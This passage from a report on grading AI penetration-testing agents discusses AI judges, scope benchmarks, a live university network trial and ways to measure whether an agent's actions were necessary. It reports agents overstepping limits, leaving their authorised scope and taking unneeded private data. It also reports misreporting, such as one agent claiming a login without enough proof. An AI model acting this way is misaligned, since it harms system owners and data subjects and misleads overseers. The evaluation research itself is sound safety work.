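| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.07 | 0.60 |

The best judge agreed with the experts on 85 per cent of answers overall, but less often on operational security, which covers how the agent went about its work. Claude 3.5 Haiku was nearly as good at judging whether the agent reached its objectives, but almost useless at judging how discreetly it did so. All of these models are now old, so the gap between the two kinds of judgement matters more than the scores themselves.

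Proving that an agent didn't do something requires searching the whole record. One account on the network was out of scope, and some weaker judges checked only a handful of tool calls, didn't see it, and concluded that the agent had never touched it. Another judge had to decide whether the agent had avoided repeating scans, but failed it because its few scans didn't prove enough. More precise wording fixed this.

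The rubric sometimes favours doing more. Its questions on thoroughness can include whether an agent kept looking for other uses of a technique after it had worked once. That is sensible if the client wants every flaw found, but it penalises an agent hired to prove one claim and stop.

Human experts don't always agree either. The PentestJudge experts agreed when they graded the same run. But in the later *ScopeBench* study, Caldwell and colleagues asked five experts whether an agent had left its scope in each of 100 runs, and the experts were unanimous on only 68. The AI judge agreed with them on 67 of those 68. Most of the runs it wrongly flagged had also been flagged by one or two experts.

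Unlike that judge, which was too strict, the ones that Seah and colleagues tested were usually too lenient. National AI institutes ran the exercise on tasks involving fraud and leaks of private information. One AI judge disagreed with human annotators in 15 to 36 per cent of cases, depending on the language, and another in 23 to 41 per cent. Some judges passed agents that had begun a malicious task and then paused to ask a question.

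A review of 111 studies, reported in *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot* (Markovic, 2026), found that agents take plausible output as proof that an action worked. The reviewers warn against letting one model both act and decide whether it succeeded, and they want evaluators to measure how well the agent cleans up.

### A test on a live university network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* reports the most realistic comparison of agents with professionals. Ten paid professionals and several AI agents looked for flaws in a university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines, and the study compared up to ten hours of work from each.

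Someone on the research team watched every agent session live and could end it by killing the program, shutting down its machine or cutting its connection. The university's IT staff also watched the network. The professionals had instructions to pause and ask permission if an action seemed more likely to do harm than to provide value. The agents' prompt didn't include this instruction, but it did include one to identify disruptive exploits without triggering them.

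ARTEMIS, the researchers' own system for coordinating several AI agents, came second overall in its better configuration and beat nine of the ten professionals. Nine of its 11 findings were valid. Its other configuration came seventh, with 6 valid findings out of 11. Most of the professionals submitted no invalid findings. In one case ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in with a default password, without noticing that it had too little proof. The server had only sent it back to the login page.

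The researchers saw no out-of-scope or unsafe activity from anyone. This is encouraging, but the agents were under constant supervision. It is also only weak evidence that they did no more than necessary, because the study's definition of unsafe activity covered outages, lost data, account lockouts and phishing, but not reading more than a proof required.

The scoring rewarded larger proofs. A finding earned points for severity and for difficulty, which depended on how hard the flaw was to detect (*D*) and to exploit (*X*). A tester who demonstrated real impact, such as running code or taking data, received *D* + *X* for difficulty, while one who only confirmed that the conditions for the flaw were present received *D* − 0.2*X*. For a critical SQL injection flaw with 8 points for severity and *D* and *X* both at 4, exploiting the flaw earned 16 points and confirming its conditions earned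 11.2.

This affected the ranking. One professional had the highest severity score, 64, but only 21.8 points for difficulty, and finished fourth. Going by the published ratings, exploiting every finding would have raised the difficulty score above 80 and put this person first. Exploitation does show skill, which the researchers wanted to measure, but an agent trained on this score would learn that stopping at confirmation loses points. Yu and colleagues at least removed one such incentive by not counting it as a new finding when a tester exported more data through access they already had.

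### Why necessity is harder to grade than scope

To grade scope, a judge compares what the agent did with what the owner allowed. This can sometimes be automated. In *ScopeBench*, where no permitted route leads to the flag, submitting the flag proves a violation. That check caught 227 violations, and the AI judge found 331 more by reading the records.

To judge whether an action was necessary, a grader also has to know which smaller action would have been enough, and the record of the run may not show this. *SkillScope* (2026) makes the same distinction between authority and necessity for AI agents' tools, counting an action as over-privileged if it falls outside the authority the user gave or is unnecessary for the task.

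The nearest existing test of necessity, *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026), is about private data. It contains 1,182 everyday tasks and specifies before each run what information the task requires. An item counts as necessary only if the agent can't complete the task correctly without it, and a task can have several minimal solutions. In one example, an agent that needed only one vital sign also fetched the patient's national ID and home address.

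All ten models took unneeded data, in 7 to 52 per cent of tasks. Zhang and colleagues also calculated the rate among completed tasks only, so that refusing tasks wouldn't lower a model's rate. That range was 8 to 54 per cent. Models that completed more tasks tended to take more unneeded data, though GPT-5.1 completed nearly as many as the model with the highest rate and took unneeded data less than half as often.

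Zhang and colleagues could grade whether an action was necessary because they built the tasks and made sure a narrow request would work. Nobody has done this for a client's live network. A judge could instead remove one of the agent's actions or tools and rerun the task on a copy of the network to see whether it still succeeds. *PRISM* (2026) does this with tools, and finds that counting how often an agent uses a tool is a poor substitute because it treats exploratory calls as necessary.

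### Comparison with an expert's proof

For security tests, a practical benchmark would be the least intrusive proof an expert could find that met the managers' standard. The expert would work on a copy of the system, knowing where the flaw was. The judge would then compare the agent's proof with the expert's. At the clinic, if the managers accept 0.90, the expert's proof is to read the planted record, which has an impact of 5.

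| What the agent did | Impact | Excess over the expert | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent the test request and stopped | 2 | None | Proved too little |
| Read the planted record | 5 | 0 | Did what was needed |
| Read one real record | 50 | 45 | Did too much |
| Read the planted record, then a real one | 55 | 50 | Did too much |
| Copied the database | 5,000 | 4,995 | Did too much |

The fourth agent's error is the easiest to catch. It already had enough evidence when it opened the real file, so a judge who knows the managers' standard can see, without consulting an expert, that the second reading was unnecessary. Judging the third agent does require an expert, because that agent never tried the gentler proof.

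An expert may also miss a proof that requires less action, so an agent that matches the expert could still have done more than was needed. If an agent finds such a proof, that proof should become the new standard.

The comparison is also unfair to an agent that had to search for the flaw. An expert who already knows about it needs one request, while the agent may have needed forty to find it. The judge could leave the search out of the comparison and check only whether it followed the rules, but then an agent could hide needless reading in its search. It would be fairer to compare the agent with a second expert who starts with no more information than the agent had, but this would be quite expensive.

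Sometimes there is no single least intrusive proof. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026) studied the permissions that Microsoft and Google publish for their online services. For about 30 per cent of the tasks Xu generated from the main Microsoft tables, and 3 per cent of those based on Google's, two or more sets of permissions were each as small as possible, and none contained another. For example, to read a project's details in Google's BigQuery database, an agent can use a permission covering 286 operations, some of which change data, or a read-only permission covering 565.

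Which of these is safer depends on whether the owner worries more about damage or exposure. For 29 per cent of such pairs at Google, two reasonable measures of risk ranked the permissions in opposite orders. An expert at the clinic could face a similar choice between opening one file and keeping an account for a week. If the owner didn't say beforehand which kind of impact matters more, the judge should therefore accept any proof unless another would have had less impact of every kind.

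The comparison must also cover failed runs. If the judge examined only successful proofs, it would miss an agent that opened a hundred files and proved nothing. In *ScopeBench*, 285 of the 558 violations came from runs in which the agent never obtained the flag. The expert's proof can still set a limit for these runs, because an agent that had more impact than that proof and proved nothing has both done too much and failed to show the capability.

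An expert can provide a standard for how much action was needed only when an expert can prove the same thing. If an agent demonstrates an attack that nobody else has managed, the judge can check whether the agent stayed within its permissions and whether it continued after it had enough evidence, but not whether a less intrusive proof existed.
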